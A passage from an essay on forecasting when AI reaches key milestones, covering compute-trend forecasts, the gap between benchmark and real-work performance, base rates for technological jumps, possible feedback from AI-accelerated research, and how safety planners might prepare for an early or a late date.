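Forecasts based on long trends have a mixed record over longer periods. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, then extended past growth in computing to predict when that much would be available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which was about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, although most of its assumptions held up. A later model of the same type gave 2040, but its estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms would improve were too low. Updating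 them with newer data, without changing the method, moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg also extended long trends in computing power around 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. These forecasts look better today than most from their time, but people remember the ones that turned out well, and Moravec's two dates were thirty years apart.

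Todd's results come from a single period in which the faster trend happened to continue. All the forecasts depended on the same event, so they are closer to one test than to dozens. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious forecasters would have been right just as clearly.

A forecast can also be right about benchmark scores but wrong about how well AI does real work. Naam finds that AI reaches 80 percent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates from benchmark trends are 33 to 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on METR's tests, where task length doubles every 129 days, the gap would delay practical milestones by less than two years. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly on real work, in which case the delay keeps growing, so a forecaster should estimate that rate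 separately.

### The dispute over base rates

AI Impacts has argued that forecasters should start from the low rate of large jumps among technologies in general, and depart from it only for strong reasons specific to AI. Sempere's figures suggest that 8 to 24 percent of technologies ever have a large jump, and that those have about a 1 percent chance of one each year. A technology picked at random would then have a 1 to 2 percent chance of one in a decade. This is a sensible starting point because large jumps are rare, even though people often predict them.

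This base rate applies before a large jump has happened. The survey's only figure for what follows a jump is the rough minimum of 16 percent. AI's jumps in 2024 and 2026 were also worth months or a couple of years of progress, rather than ten years. Small jumps like these are much more common and may be less useful for predicting what comes next.

The dispute over the starting probability matters less as evidence accumulates. By the earlier formula, someone who initially gave the faster rate a 1 percent chance would raise that to 31 percent after a year of scores on the faster line, and to 79 percent after fifteen months. A low base rate is a good reason to demand evidence in the first months after a jump, but not to dismiss a full year of such scores.

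The opposing argument is that no past technology offers a fair comparison, because AI, unlike steam engines or superconductors, can do the research that improves it. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, so the rate of progress keeps rising. If this is right, both the old rate and the faster rate are too low for forecasting distant milestones.

The effect is larger for more distant milestones. Suppose progress starts at 14.2 points a year and gets 20 percent faster with every 10 points gained. The next 20 points then take 1.2 years, compared with 1.4 at a constant rate, while the next 100 points take 3.2 years, compared with 7. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about next year's models but disagree by years about when AI will surpass people at everything.

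Public scores don't yet show such a feedback. If the 20 percent figure is right, the record should have risen about a quarter faster from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 than from o1-mini to GPT-5, but it rose at the same pace. The expected difference was only about 3 points, so the scores can't rule out a feedback. Anthropic's internal scores fit a feedback better, though they are subject to all the doubts about METR's measurement.

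Research needs computing power for experiments, not just researchers, and good ideas get harder to find. In the AI Futures Project's December model, progress after AI takes over research could lead to superintelligence within months or slow down until companies obtained more computing power. The result depended on whether AI's judgement about research improved faster than ideas became harder to find. Computers have also helped to design better computer chips for decades without causing runaway progress.

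The possibility of feedback is a good reason to add another hypothesis, in which the rate of progress rises, and to give it more weight for AI than for ships or lamps. The older cases are still relevant, because the limits that ended their bursts, such as a lack of money and exhausted methods, could also apply to AI.

### Planning for two dates

Someone planning safety research or policy should not plan for the average date. In the earlier example, the milestone was either 17 or 37 months away, and the average was 23 months. A safety project that takes 20 months would finish before the average date, but it would be three months late at the faster rate and more than a year early at the old one. Its chance of being ready in time is therefore the probability of the old rate. A smaller project that takes a year would be ready in both cases.

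Waiting for clear evidence also uses up time to prepare. Strong evidence for the faster rate takes nine months to a year, which leaves only five to eight months before the early date. Any measure that takes longer than that to prepare, such as new legislation or a secure data centre, has to start while the rate is still in doubt. Mowshowitz advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. Governments can follow the same advice by tying safety requirements to a measured capability rather than to a calendar year, which would suit only one of the two dates.
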